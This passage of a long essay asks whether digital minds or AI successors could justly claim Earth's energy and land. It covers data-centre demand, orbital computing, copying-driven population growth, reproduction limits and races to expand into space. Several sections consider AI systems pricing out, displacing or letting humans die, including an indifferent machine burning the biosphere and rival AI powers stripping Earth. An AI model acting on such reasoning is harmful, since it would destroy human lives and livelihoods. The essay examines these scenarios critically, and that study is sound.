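Some communities oppose new data centres, partly because residents blame them for higher electricity bills. In *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, Tom's Hardware quotes the IEA as finding no clear relationship so far between data centre growth and electricity prices. A large new customer can lower other people's bills by sharing the cost of an underused grid, or raise them if the grid operator has to build new lines and spreads the cost over everyone.

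The IEA suggests connecting data centres sooner if they agree to cut their consumption when the grid runs short. These terms are much less generous than those Waldron's thirsty newcomers get, because existing customers keep what they were using and the newcomer takes what is left. That seems fair when the newcomer is a company whose customers can wait an hour for an answer, but it would be harder to defend if the newcomer were a being with needs of its own.

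The demand comes from businesses and the people who use their products, so these figures are not evidence that such beings exist. The IEA notes that the main AI providers reported three times as many active users in a year and five times as much revenue. The figures do show how quickly demand for computing can outgrow the grid's capacity, which would matter if some of the computers later ran minds with moral status.

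### Computers in orbit

On 25 November 2026, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) gave SpaceX permission to launch up to a million solar-powered data centre satellites in a project called Starmind (Los Angeles Times, *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million data center satellites*, 2026). Each satellite would generate up to 250 kilowatts and shed its heat into space through radiators, according to New Atlas' *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*.

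A million such satellites would have a peak output of 250 gigawatts, about twice the 120 gigawatts that Tom's Hardware gives for all the data centres on Earth. They would take up no farmland and add almost nothing to the planet's heat. They would still depend on Earth for chips, panels and rockets, so the equipment shortages would remain.

The FCC's approval of SpaceX's orbital data centers is weak evidence that they will be built. *FCC Approves SpaceX to Launch 1 Million Orbital Data Centers* (Neenan, 2026) gives deadlines of November 2033 for the first satellite and November 2040 for the full constellation. Amazon's satellite business, the operator Viasat and the American Astronomical Society asked the FCC to refuse approval. The Los Angeles Times lists worries about collisions, satellites that fail to leave orbit, and debris that could hurt people. SpacePolicyOnline's *FCC Approves Elon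 Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers* (2026) adds a concern about how so many satellites burning up would affect the atmosphere.

Low orbit could therefore become crowded too. Using 1.2 × 10¹⁵ watts there would take nearly five billion satellites of this size. A system that large would have to be much farther from Earth, where there is more room but less industry to support it.

### How long the early period might last

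Armstrong and Sandberg's estimate that dismantling Mercury would take 31 years is the most detailed available, but the 31 years begin when the first square kilometre of solar panels is working on the planet. The estimate doesn't include the time needed to invent self-copying factories and get them to Mercury.

Starmind offers another starting point. If SpaceX meets its 2040 deadline, orbital computing would then need about twelve doublings to grow from 250 gigawatts to 1.2 × 10¹⁵ watts, which would warm Earth by about 2 degrees if used on Earth. It would reach that level around 2064 if it doubled every two years, or around 2101 if it doubled every five. Both dates assume that builders move beyond low orbit when it fills up, and no one has shown that they can.

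The early period of scarcity seems more likely to last decades than months or millennia, but there is little evidence for this judgement. Very capable AI might shorten the period by solving the engineering problems. It might also lead to large numbers of digital minds sooner, in which case the period would begin before the first useful factory had left Earth.

### Priced out of land and energy

Humans could lose access to Earth's resources before any expansion into space, even if no one makes a moral claim against them. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies serve people largely because they depend on people's work. Workers spend their wages, which determines much of what gets produced. If AI did the work instead, most of the income would go elsewhere, and production would shift accordingly.

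In the milder version of Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, people remain well off but control a shrinking part of the economy. In the more extreme version, AI systems outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials, and necessities become too expensive for many people even though total output is growing. Kulveit and colleagues think a permanent loss of human influence could plausibly end in extinction, because "human flourishing requires substantial resources in global terms".

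If a hectare of land earns $800 a year growing wheat but would earn $8,000 a year powering AI, its owner has a good reason to switch. As more owners do so, wheat becomes scarcer and its price rises, until a hectare of wheat also earns $8,000. People who own shares in AI companies can still afford bread, but those who have only their labour to sell may not be able to.

The claim about substantial resources is right for Earth, where farming occupies nearly half of the habitable land. It would stop being true of energy once there was a large industry in space, because ten billion people could live very well on a few trillionths of the Sun's output. Even then, a person with no income could starve while food was plentiful, so the political half of the argument doesn't depend on scarcity. The IEA's finding on electricity prices suggests that AI has not yet begun to price people out of energy in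 general.

In this scenario, the people who can't buy bread are in need, and the owners of the converted fields are like Waldron's group with the last waterhole. His argument would then give humans a claim on resources that AI systems or their owners had bought legally, but the claim would help them only if someone enforced it.

### Why an indifferent machine might burn the forests

Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, argues that even a machine with no interest in humans would have a reason to destroy the living world, because living things contain energy it could use. The Sun has vastly more energy, but Soares argues that the machine doesn't have to choose between them. It would harvest a forest as well as the Sun if harvesting the forest yielded more energy than it used. More energy early on would let the machine expand faster and so reach more galaxies before they recede beyond its range.

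Soares guesses that burning the living things on a square metre of Earth would release about ten times the energy of the sunlight that falls on it in a day. That is about right for an average square metre of land. All living things together contain roughly 550 billion tonnes of carbon, and burning them would release about 2 × 10²² joules. The Sun emits that much energy in a twenty-thousandth of a second, but humanity would take about 35 years to use it at the present rate. For a machine that has just started to build, it would be a large amount of fuel close at hand.

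Soares's test of whether the harvest is worthwhile works best when machinery is plentiful. Early on, the machine will have a limited number of harvesters, trucks and furnaces, and any it sends into a forest can't be used elsewhere. The world's proven reserves of coal, oil and gas contain about twice as much energy as all living things, in a much more concentrated form, and humans have already built the mines and wells. A machine that needed energy quickly would probably start there. The biosphere's nearness doesn't by itself make it the best place to begin, though burning the fossil fuel reserves quickly would still be terrible for people, and the forests might come next.

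Need could not justify a machine burning the Amazon to reach a few more galaxies, because the machine could function perfectly well without them.

### What ten years would cost

Suppose successors did care about expanding and agreed to put it off for ten years to spare Earth. A ship that leaves a year later can reach a sphere whose radius is about one light-year shorter. The present limit is 16.5 billion light-years, and volume depends on the cube of the radius, so the share lost for each year of delay is

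3 × 1 / 16,500,000,000 ≈ 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰

or one part in 5.5 billion, which agrees with Ord's round figure of one in five billion. Ten years would put about 36 of his 20 billion reachable galaxies out of reach. Stars would also go on shining unused. The Sun has about five billion years left, so ten years of its light is another two parts in a billion. Shulman and Bostrom's proposed human share of 0.01% would cost the successors tens of thousands of times more than the delay.

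Sparing Earth might delay humanity's successors by less than ten years. If an industry doubles every *T* years, starting with a fraction *f* of the equipment delays it by *T* × log₂(1/*f*) years. Successors who got half of Earth's industry instead of all of it would lose only one doubling time. If they got 1%, they would lose about 6.6 doublings, or about ten years if each doubling took eighteen months. By this measure, splitting the planet evenly would delay them very little, and leaving humans 99% of it wouldn't delay them much more.

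In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom pointed out that every second of delay in using the energy of distant stars loses the chance of an enormous number of good lives. But he concluded that even a utilitarian should care far more about whether expansion happens safely than about when it happens, because the galaxies will last for billions of years. He estimated that reducing the risk of permanent failure by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. By the calculation above, waiting about 55 million years would lose 1% of the reachable volume.

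The same reasoning applies to humans deciding when to build successors. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that humanity could wait even 1,000 years before creating superintelligence and still end up with far more than the small share of resources that AI systems might otherwise leave it. Waiting that long would lose about one part in 5.5 million of the reachable volume. People alive now would lose much more, since they would miss any cures or longer lives that the technology could bring.

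The calculation is much less reassuring if the successors are impatient. One reader of the essay objects that a superintelligence might value early results more than late ones and convert the biosphere into computers at once. At a discount rate of 5% a year, the same results would be worth about 39% less if they came ten years later. A superintelligence with that discount rate would give up a great deal to avoid the delay, although its impatience would be a preference rather than a need.

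Nor would the small percentage persuade an indifferent machine or a strict total utilitarian, since 36 galaxies still contain trillions of stars.

### A temporary need and a permanent loss

Suppose that in 2038 digital minds really need 100 gigawatts and can get only 40 from orbit. Their need-based claim on Earth's grids is for the other 60. If orbital supply reaches 100 gigawatts in 2040 and the number of digital minds has not grown, the claim falls to zero and humans may have their electricity back. This is dormant supersession, which lasts only as long as the shortage. It supports power rationing, a lease on some desert, or a temporary tax to pay for launches.

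Scarcity before expansion into space is temporary, so it can't justify measures that outlast it. A farmer can clear solar panels from a field and plant it again after a few years, but nobody can bring back an extinct species, and an ice sheet melted by waste heat may take thousands of years to regrow. If humans died during the shortage, no one would be left to get anything back when it ended, so a temporary need can't justify their deaths.

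A machine might offer to restore humanity later. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* concedes, in a reply to a reader, that a stingy superintelligence could let people die and then recreate the species from genetic data and internet archives when it was convenient. The reply adds that this would kill everyone now living. It also wouldn't return what had been taken, because Earth would go to different people from those who lost it.

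Digital minds may be better able than people to survive a shortage. A computer can save a program's state to a disk, which needs no power to keep it, and restart the program years later. If a digital mind could stop and resume this way without harm, electricity would be less urgent for it than insulin is for a diabetic, and its claim might be mainly to safe storage and a firm restart date. Losing forty years would still be serious for a mind with friends or unfinished work, and stored minds would have to trust whoever controlled when they restarted. But if there were too little power for everyone to run at once, a stored mind could still resume later, while a person left without food or heat would die.

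## Growth models: whether new minds could use up any supply

A trillion digital minds could live on a tiny fraction of the Sun's output, but software is easy to copy, so their number might keep growing. If successors keep multiplying, they will eventually need more than any fixed supply can provide. The scarcity premise could then become true again, long after industry has spread into space.

### Fifty-one doublings

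Ten billion digital minds at 20 watts each would use 2 × 10¹¹ watts, about a ninetieth of what humanity uses now. If their number doubled every year, they would need as much power as all the sunlight that reaches Earth after 20 years. The number of years before they needed the Sun's whole output would be

log₂(3.8 × 10²⁶ / 2 × 10¹¹) ≈ 51

Hardware that ran minds on a thousandth of the power would delay that point by only ten years. The Milky Way emits about as much light as a hundred billion Suns, enough for only 37 more doublings. All the other galaxies within reach would add another 30.

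The successors couldn't collect that energy in time anyway. Only a few hundred stars lie within 37 light-years of the Sun, and most are much dimmer. Light takes more than 70,000 years to reach the far side of the galaxy.

A civilization that spreads in every direction at the speed of light fills a sphere whose volume grows with the cube of time, and the expansion of space tightens this limit. Any steady exponential growth eventually overtakes cubic growth. Sandberg (1996), in *Re: accept no limits*, a message to an internet mailing list, concluded that exponential growth of anything is possible only in the "short" term, though he added that the short term could be very long.

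How long depends on the growth rate. If the sphere has radius *R* and its edge moves outwards at speed *v*, its volume grows by a fraction 3*v*/*R* each year. To keep up with a population that grows at rate *r*, the edge has to move at *rR*/3, which equals the speed of light *c* when

*R* = 3*c* / *r*

At 1% a year, this happens when the sphere's radius is 300 light-years. For a population that doubles every year, *r* is 0.69 and the radius is 4.3 light-years, about the distance to the nearest star.

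*The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014) credits this "light cage limit" to a 2002 paper by the engineer Colin McInnes, while *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026) calls it the Asimov Limit. *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications for the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2018) estimates that a human population growing about 1% a year would reach the limit between 2900 and 3400. If growth falls to zero first, as some projections suggest, humanity would not reach it.

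Digital minds might copy themselves much less often than once a year, but they also might not die. Centauri Dreams' *Stagnant Supercivilizations and Interstellar Travel* (2017) quotes Carl Sagan and William Newman's argument that a society of immortals would need stricter population control than a society of mortals. If every digital mind made one copy a century and nobody deleted any, the original ten billion and their copies would need the Sun's entire power output in about 5,100 years.

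McInnes thought a civilization at the limit would either collapse or agree to stop growing. *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2009) adds that some civilizations may have grown slowly from the start. The mathematics shows that exponential growth must end, but not how. Growth could also end because each new mind is too poor to pay for another.

### Why minds that copy easily could stay poor

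Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that population tends to grow until people have barely enough to live on. A reviewer on Econlib calls this model a "colossal failure" for biological humans, who have become much richer as their numbers have grown. But the reviewer accepts the economist Robin Hanson's argument that the model would hold for minds that people could copy like software.

*If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) considers "uploads", computer models of particular human brains. In its example, someone offers to pay for a copy of an upload who works as a contract lawyer. She agrees if she expects the copy to earn enough for a life worth living. The copy can even start in debt and repay the cost of its hardware from its wages. If a few lawyers think this way, they will keep copying themselves until fees fall to the lowest that any one of them will accept. Many other lawyers will then lose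 their work, and a large share of those still practising will be copies of one person.

Hanson assumed that uploads would arrive before human-level AI. Developers have focused instead on training AI systems from data, but his argument requires only that someone can copy a worker for roughly the price of the hardware.

In a later formal model, Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, writes total output as

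*Y* = *A L*^α *K*^β *M*^γ

Here *A* is the level of technology, *L* is labour, *M* is ordinary computers and *K* is all other capital. Labour includes humans and any machines intelligent enough to replace them. The competitive wage is what one more worker adds to output, α*Y*/*L*. Once machines can replace people, investors keep building them until a machine's wage just covers its cost. Wages then fall as fast as computer prices.

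Hanson assumes, among other things, that computer prices halve every two years. The economy then doubles every 18 months instead of every 16 years, while wages halve every two years. For both to happen, the number of workers must double about every ten months, slightly faster than in the example of the ten billion minds.

Hanson cited a projection from historical trends, with large uncertainties, that the world economy would start doubling every year or two around 2025. It was growing by about 3% a year at that time. Economists also disagree about whether full automation would raise or lower wages. Trammell and Korinek find that it could do either, depending on returns to scale, the importance of natural resources and the direction of technical change. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* argues that new technology might hold wages up for a time, but that land and energy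 will eventually become the main constraints, because investment cannot create more of them. Investment in space could delay this by enormously increasing the supply of usable energy. If the number of minds kept doubling, they would need another star after at most 51 doublings.

People who own capital could do very well. Hanson points out that if humans kept a constant share of the world's capital, their incomes could rise rapidly as wages fell, and they could stop working. But this wealth would also strengthen the successors' need-based claim. Humans living off their investments beside digital workers who could barely pay for electricity would resemble Waldron's group with the last waterhole, except that the humans' wealth would be growing.

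### A basic income with no limit on claimants

Giving digital workers money might not make them less poor. A mind with a little more than it needs can pay for a copy of itself, so doubling the welfare budget could end up supporting twice as many minds at the same low standard of living. Shulman and Bostrom write that this kind of population growth would make claims to public support "effectively insatiable".

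Their basic-income example shows how quickly this could happen. Suppose a world government has $100 trillion a year and pays ten billion people $10,000 each. Ten billion digital minds then become eligible, and their number doubles every year. After ten years there are about ten trillion, and an equal share is about $10 a year. At ten cents a kilowatt-hour, electricity alone for a 20-watt mind costs about $18 a year.

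If revenue grew as fast as output does in Hanson's model, it would increase about a hundredfold in those ten years, raising the payment to about $1,000. That is plenty for a digital mind, but less than the World Bank's extreme poverty line of $3 a day.

Paying humans more because they need more would protect them while the money lasted, but payments to digital minds would still shrink each year. The digital minds would also soon be a huge majority of voters and could change the payments and the property laws. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that a society with a basic income would have to start regulating reproduction soon.

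### What experts expected in 2025

Nobody knows how fast digital minds would multiply, or whether anyone will create them. For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025, including 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research or policy, 7 professional forecasters, and 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics. The survey defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience, and counted only those whose capacity for welfare was at least roughly that of a typical human.

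The median respondent thought there was a 90% chance that digital minds are possible in principle and a 73% chance that someone will eventually create one. The median probability that this will happen by 2030 was 20%, rising to 50% by 2050.

Caviola and Saad then asked respondents to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040, and to estimate how many years it would take for all digital minds together to have as much capacity to be benefited or harmed as a given number of humans.

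| Number of humans matched | Median answer | Mean, excluding "never" |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 year | 12.9 years |
| 1 million | 2 years | 33.2 years |
| 1 billion | 5 years | 89.2 years |
| 1 trillion | 10 years | 497.6 years |

Each row is a thousandfold increase on the one before, or about ten doublings. By the median answers, the first ten doublings after the 1,000 mark take one year, the next ten take three and the last ten take five. Growth slows, but the total still doubles every six months at the end. The means are much higher because a few respondents expected the process to take centuries or longer.

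Caviola and Saad report one comment that assumes a digital mind needs about 10¹⁵ calculations a second, like a human brain. A leading AI chip of 2023 runs at roughly that speed on 700 watts, so a trillion minds on such chips would use 7 × 10¹⁴ watts, about 40 times what humanity uses now. At 20 watts each, they would need slightly more than humanity's present supply. The ten-year forecast therefore depends on much more efficient chips, much more energy, or both. Respondents mentioned energy as a possible constraint, along with weak demand, shortage of capital and government bans. But they noted that whoever trained the first digital mind would probably have enough computers to run many copies immediately.

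Respondents leaned slightly towards expecting these minds to have good lives. On a scale from 1 (strongly negative) to 7 (strongly positive), their median forecast of net welfare after ten years was 5 and the mean was 4.4, though a fifth of respondents expected it to be negative.

The survey is weak evidence for any particular date. Caviola and Saad recruited partly through digital-minds research groups, and warn that people who consider digital minds likely or important were probably overrepresented. They also asked about total welfare capacity, not the number of minds, so a few super-beneficiaries could account for much of the total. Most respondents doubted this would happen within ten years.

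### Who is responsible for a need that someone created

A company might create a billion digital minds, give them enough electricity for one year, and then demand a country's power stations because the minds will otherwise die. The company created this need and has no claim of its own. But the minds didn't choose to exist, and like the stranded children in Waldron's third story, they have done nothing to weaken their claim to help. If the company can't keep them alive, other people may have to.

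The company should still pay. Bostrom and Shulman hold that anyone who creates an AI with moral status must consider its welfare, even if they only start a new copy of another developer's system. The rest of society would owe only what the company could not provide, and could later recover the cost from the company's assets.

Unlike Waldron's children, whose number is fixed, these minds can multiply. In the earlier waterhole example, groups F and G have 100 people each, and each person needs four litres a day, so 1,000 litres a day are enough. If group F doubles to 200 people, the two groups need 1,200 litres and somebody will die however they divide the water. Newcomers who keep multiplying therefore eventually destroy the basis of their own claim to a share.

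Displacing humans would not solve the problem either. Suppose successors already use all of the Sun's output except the sunlight that reaches Earth, and their number doubles every year. Taking that sunlight too would support their growth for another fiftieth of a second. Taking only the 10¹⁵ watts that ten billion people need would support it for about a ten-thousandth of a second. Taking resources from humans would therefore not meet the successors' needs for long if they kept multiplying, and it would be unnecessary if they stopped before reaching the limit.

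Even so, Earth's sunlight could keep 8.5 quadrillion minds running at 20 watts each. If those minds already existed and were about to lose their power, refusing to help might kill them, and it would be hard to dismiss their claim just because more minds would follow. But minds that don't exist yet have no needs, so a rule that prevents people from creating minds they can't support doesn't deprive anyone of what they need.

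### Bonds, permits and quotas

Shulman and Bostrom ask what would happen if humans could put garden waste into a machine and get a baby every few minutes. Society would probably restrict its use, because otherwise a few irresponsible parents could bankrupt the welfare system. They suggest that parents might have to post a bond large enough to meet each child's needs, or that the government might issue a limited number of permits.

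For a 20-watt mind, a fund of about $600 that earned 3% a year would pay for electricity indefinitely at ten cents a kilowatt-hour. Hardware and repairs would cost more. But if energy became scarce, its price would rise and the fund would run short. A safer rule would require creators to build a power supply for each new mind and set aside enough to maintain it. The population could then grow no faster than the energy supply. Once all sunlight was claimed, nobody could meet the requirement, so growth would stop while existing minds were still provided for.

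Permits allow a government to stop growth earlier, for example to keep some sunlight in reserve. They also prevent one very rich owner from posting bonds for a trillion loyal copies. But somebody has to decide how many permits to issue and who gets them. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that people who copy themselves might have to share their vote with the copies.

Hanson would rather tax uploads and their copies than forbid them, and would give the money to people who lost out. He acknowledges that, if each copy is counted separately, this would take money from the poor and give it to the relatively rich. A tax would slow the growth without capping it.

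All these measures work best if creators know what they are creating. In Caviola and Saad's survey, the median estimate was that humans would have intended to create only 37% of the digital minds existing ten years after the first, though respondents were sharply divided. A company that thinks its software feels nothing will not post a bond for it. Regulators would have to include systems that might be minds, which would impose costs on many businesses whose software feels nothing.

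### The freedom to have descendants

Shulman and Bostrom recognise that people would see similar restrictions on humans as a violation of reproductive liberty. If digital minds have the same moral status as humans, denying them that liberty looks unfair. There is also reason to distrust anyone who claims there are too many people. The Econlib review calls Malthus's model "a perennial rationale for savagery", and governments have forcibly sterilised people in the name of population control.

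The baby machine answers the charge of unfairness well, because it shows that requiring a bond would also be reasonable for humans who could copy themselves. Ordinary human reproduction is much slower. Hanson mentions the Hutterites, a religious group in the United States who averaged nine children per family for a century. That multiplies a population by about four and a half each generation, while a digital mind could make that many copies in an afternoon. A government could also limit copying without interfering with anyone's body, by restricting access to hardware.

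In many cases the objection from reproductive liberty would not apply, because a company that copies a worker is expanding its staff, not exercising that liberty. The median respondent in Caviola and Saad's survey expected companies to produce 65% of digital minds.

The hard case is a digital mind that wants one child when nobody dies and the population has reached its limit. But a digital mind, unlike a human, can run more slowly. A parent with a right to 20 watts could give 10 to its child, and each could live at roughly half speed. If a rule fixed each family's total power, digital minds could still have descendants without creating needs that others had to meet. Bostrom and Shulman argue that regulation must prevent the creation of minds without adequately good lives, so the rule would also have to set a minimum share for each mind.

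Lasting abundance therefore depends on nearly everyone obeying a rule about reproduction, as well as on the size of the universe. If one digital mind in a million ignored the rule and its descendants doubled every year while everyone else's numbers stayed constant, those descendants would make up half the population in 20 years. Bostrom and Shulman accept that society would have to be able to inspect privately owned computers. They suggest a digital inspector that reports any crimes and forgets everything else it saw.

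Inspection would be harder across a galaxy and impossible across much of the reachable universe. *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (2022) calculates that if a civilization expands at more than about 26% of the speed of light, signals from most of the volume it eventually settles can never reach its home galaxy. Nobody at home could find out whether settlers there were keeping the rule, so the settlers would need their own way of enforcing it before they left.

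## Strategic models and space law: races to expand

Even if successors limit their numbers and every group has far more energy than it needs, they could still run short of things that more matter can't supply. Only one group can be the most powerful, only one can be first to reach a particular star, and each is safe only if its neighbours can't overpower it. If every group's resources grew equally, none would improve its position relative to the others.

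Bostrom and Shulman expect unclaimed resources in space to become much more important as robots and digital minds multiply. A society that could use them might quickly grow far larger than societies that couldn't, and leave them powerless in a conflict. A race to grow seems more likely to them than an immediate war, because a society would lose far less by bullying a much weaker rival than by fighting an equal. They add that existing territorial and property arrangements offer no stable framework, since nearly all of the solar system's resources lie outside them.

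Delay loses far more resources when there is a rival. An industry that falls one doubling behind an equal rival stays half the rival's size for as long as both keep doubling. If the two then divide the solar system in proportion to their size, the smaller one gets a third of it instead of half. Without a rival, successors that waited ten years would lose about two billionths of the galaxies within reach.

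### Why both sides might strip the Earth

A simple game with invented numbers illustrates the problem. Two AI powers, Red and Blue, are expanding from Earth. Each can spare the planet or strip it, turning its forests, farms and cities into fuel and factories for a faster start. A power's score is its share of the resources in space, plus 0.01 if neither strips the Earth, because both mildly prefer to keep a living planet.

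| | Blue spares Earth | Blue strips Earth |
|---|---|---|
| **Red spares Earth** | Red 0.51, Blue 0.51 | Red 0.40, Blue 0.60 |
| **Red strips Earth** | Red 0.60, Blue 0.40 | Red 0.50, Blue 0.50 |

If Blue spares the Earth, Red scores 0.60 by stripping it and only 0.51 by sparing it. If Blue strips it, Red scores 0.50 by stripping it too and 0.40 by sparing it. Red therefore does better by stripping the Earth whatever Blue does, and Blue can reason the same way. The result is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both end up with 0.50 when they could have had 0.51 by sparing the Earth.

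The head start behind these numbers is small. A 60 to 40 split means one industry is one and a half times the size of the other, which is a lead of seven months if industries double every year.

An agreement to spare the Earth would work if the penalty for breaking it were large enough. With a penalty of 0.11, for example, stripping the planet scores 0.49 against a rival that spares it and 0.39 against one that doesn't, so sparing it is better in both cases. If inspectors catch only half of all violations, the penalty has to be twice as large. It also has to come before the violator grows too strong to punish.

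A smaller speed advantage would change the game too. If stripping the Earth alone raised Red's share only from 0.500 to 0.505, Red would prefer to spare it as long as Blue did the same. But if Blue stripped it, Red would still gain by joining in, so each side's choice would depend on how much it trusted the other. In general, if stripping the Earth gains a share *s* and the living planet is worth *e* to each side, a side should spare it when the chance that the other will do so is greater than *s*/*e*. That threshold is one half here but ten in the original game, where neither side should spare the Earth however much it trusts the other.

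All this assumes that the two powers care about the Earth at least slightly. If *e* were zero, they would strip it without regret and have no reason to mention it in any treaty.

Bostrom and Shulman suggest that "treaty bots", AI systems built to enforce an agreement, might let rivals make deals that no court could uphold. Two powers could build one together, but this fails if one of them can hide a flaw that the other can't detect. Alternatively, the less sophisticated side could design the bot and the more sophisticated side could inspect it. Humans would probably be the less sophisticated side and might not be able to design a capable enough bot.

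### Would the first power into space stay ahead?

The game also assumes that a head start leads to a lasting share of space. Several recent essays, all speculative, discuss whether it would.

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) asks whether the country that leads in AI could come to produce almost all of the world's output without attacking anyone. In its simplest model, an economy that starts at size *Y*₀ grows as

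*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*)

Here *k* is a constant, and output approaches infinity as *t* nears 1/(*kY*₀). An economy that starts twice as large reaches that point in half the time, so its lead keeps widening. Real growth would stop at physical limits. According to the essay, the remaining countries could trade with one another, in which case the leader would need more than half of world output to outgrow them. They could also copy the leader's technology, which Forethought considers the most convincing objection.

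A country could use space to make a temporary lead permanent. If it had 90% of world output, it might claim 90% of the solar system and keep it even after other countries caught up technologically. The essay leaves open whether a country with only 60% of output could take more than 90% of the solar system.

In a comment on the LessWrong post of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, a reader argues that even a small country could outgrow all the others with a head start of years, or perhaps months. Secrets would leak more slowly once AI systems had replaced the people who knew them. But the commenter makes an exception for a country that others attack or cut off from trade, and a country visibly about to dominate everyone else could expect one or the other.

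*3 stages of competition for the long term future*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a stronger case for a first-mover advantage. It adapts Armstrong and Sandberg's plan for a Dyson swarm to use asteroids instead of Mercury, and calculates that the first solar collectors would multiply about eightyfold in four years. If one company spent $500 million to start a swarm and a rival noticed four years later, the rival would have to spend $40 billion to catch up. Whoever built closest to the Sun could also shade everyone else's collectors.

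The author has not published the calculation, and readers questioned it. One pointed out that rivals with the same technology would probably start within a year. Another thought that self-copying space factories were so far beyond present technology that developing them quickly would take an effort larger than the Apollo programme and too large to keep secret.

A first mover might also try to stop others from following. Forethought's *Could Space Debris Block Access to Outer Space?* considers someone who leaves Earth and then fills its orbits with sand or ball bearings. Satellites could become unable to survive in the most useful orbits, but rockets could still pass through except under the worst assumptions, especially if they had better shielding. The essay warns that other ways of blocking launches may work better.

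### Racing to the stars

If several groups left the solar system, the competition could continue between the stars. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) models settlers who land at an "oasis", such as a star, grow there and then launch "seeds" towards other oases. He assumes that nobody can enforce ownership of an empty oasis, so the first to arrive keeps it. He also assumes that settlers vary in what they value and that the process lasts long enough for the fastest settlers to dominate the frontier.

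Let *N* be the number of seeds that a colony launches and *A* the number that must set out for one to survive the journey. Each colony then produces, on average,

*G* = *N* / *A*

new colonies. At the very front, Hanson finds that *G* must fall to one. If colonies there produced two each, a more impatient group could leave earlier with half as many seeds, still replace itself, and pull ahead. Settlers therefore go on trading growth for speed until they have no surplus left.

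Tough seeds become extremely valuable in such a race. If one ordinary seed in a trillion survives, doubling the seeds' ability to get through dust raises the survival rate to one in a million, and doubling it again raises the rate to one in a thousand.

Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. Settlers would take whatever supported rapid growth and move on quickly, and those who fell behind would try to catch up instead of building anything lasting. Much of the starlight might go unused because it would take too long to collect. This would not necessarily protect the Earth, since its factories and fuel would help settlers start quickly. In two cases, Hanson also finds that settlers should not launch until growth at home slows, so they might exploit the solar system thoroughly before leaving.

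The model depends heavily on the lack of property rights, and Hanson acknowledges that it leaves out coordination between colonies. In a later essay, *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), he writes that what our descendants do will depend on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial period. Another objection is that natural selection needs many generations. Hanson's settlers make many short hops, but *Space races*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, notes that long-range settlement involves few generations, so competition might lead to different strategies. If a civilization sent probes straight from the Sun to each distant galaxy, its original values would have much less chance to change.

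### Rivals from elsewhere

The race might also include aliens. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) models "grabby" civilizations, which expand at a common speed, visibly change the regions they control, and last until another such civilization displaces them.

The model assumes that life had to pass *n* very unlikely steps to reach the human level. The chance of passing them all within a time *T* is proportional to *Tⁿ*. The paper's middle estimate for *n* is six, so a planet that stays habitable ten times as long has a million times the chance. Most advanced life should then appear on long-lived planets far in the future, which makes humans surprisingly early. Hanson and colleagues explain this by proposing that grabby civilizations will soon fill the universe, so any civilization that arises independently must do so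 before then.

The model's other two parameters are how often such civilizations arise and how fast they expand. Hanson and colleagues estimate the first by treating humanity's date as typical of the civilizations' starting dates. They infer that expansion is very fast, because slower civilizations would leave large altered regions visible in the sky. They estimate that grabby civilizations already control 40–50% of the universe, that each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and that humans or their successors might meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years.

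There are reasons to doubt each part of the argument. Humanity's early appearance is less surprising if intelligent life requires few hard evolutionary steps and planets around small, long-lived stars are uninhabitable. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that machines could expand without visibly changing whole galaxies, so an ordinary-looking sky is weaker evidence than the model assumes. Hanson and colleagues also consider this possibility. In that case, expansion could be slower, and astronomers might find the borders as long arcs across the sky.

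Even if the estimates are right, aliens give successors little reason to hurry. Thirty million galaxies are 0.15% of the 20 billion that Ord counts within reach, but far more than anyone needs. If two civilizations expand towards each other at nearly the speed of light and meet after a billion years, a ten-year delay moves the border by about five light-years, and the later starter loses roughly one part in 70 million of its volume. In the game between Red and Blue, a seven-month delay meant losing a tenth of everything. Delay matters much more in the race at home because industries grow by doubling, while the edge of a civilization moves outwards at a steady speed.

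### What the law allows

An enforceable agreement would have to build on the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. Under Article I, quoted in Common Wealth's *Star Wars*, space is "the province of all mankind", and every state may explore and use it, with "free access to all areas of celestial bodies". Article II forbids states from appropriating any part of space by claiming sovereignty, using or occupying it, or any other means.

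The treaty doesn't settle who owns the ore a company mines from an asteroid. A 2015 American law lets US citizens own and sell space resources they extract, and Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have passed similar laws. The Artemis Accords, a set of principles that the United States and seven other countries signed in 2020 and many more have joined since, state that extraction is not in itself national appropriation. Supporters compare extraction to fishing on the high seas, where nobody owns the water but a crew owns its catch.

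The comparison with fishing gets weaker as the mine gets bigger, because an asteroid doesn't replenish itself as fish do. A company that extracted and sold a whole asteroid would in practice have appropriated it, even if it never claimed to own it in place. By the same reasoning, someone could legally take Mercury apart one load at a time. *3 stages of competition for the long term future* argues that every stage of building a Dyson swarm, from mining to collecting sunlight in solar orbit, already has a legal precedent.

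The Accords also provide for temporary "safety zones" around operations, where others should avoid causing harmful interference. Byers and Boley, in *Who Owns Outer Space?*, ask how temporary these zones would be around some of the most expensive infrastructure ever built, and why coordination requires boundaries at all. They also suggest that SpaceX, having moved most of its operations from California to Texas for lower taxes and lighter regulation, could threaten to move to another country, which would make strict national laws less effective.

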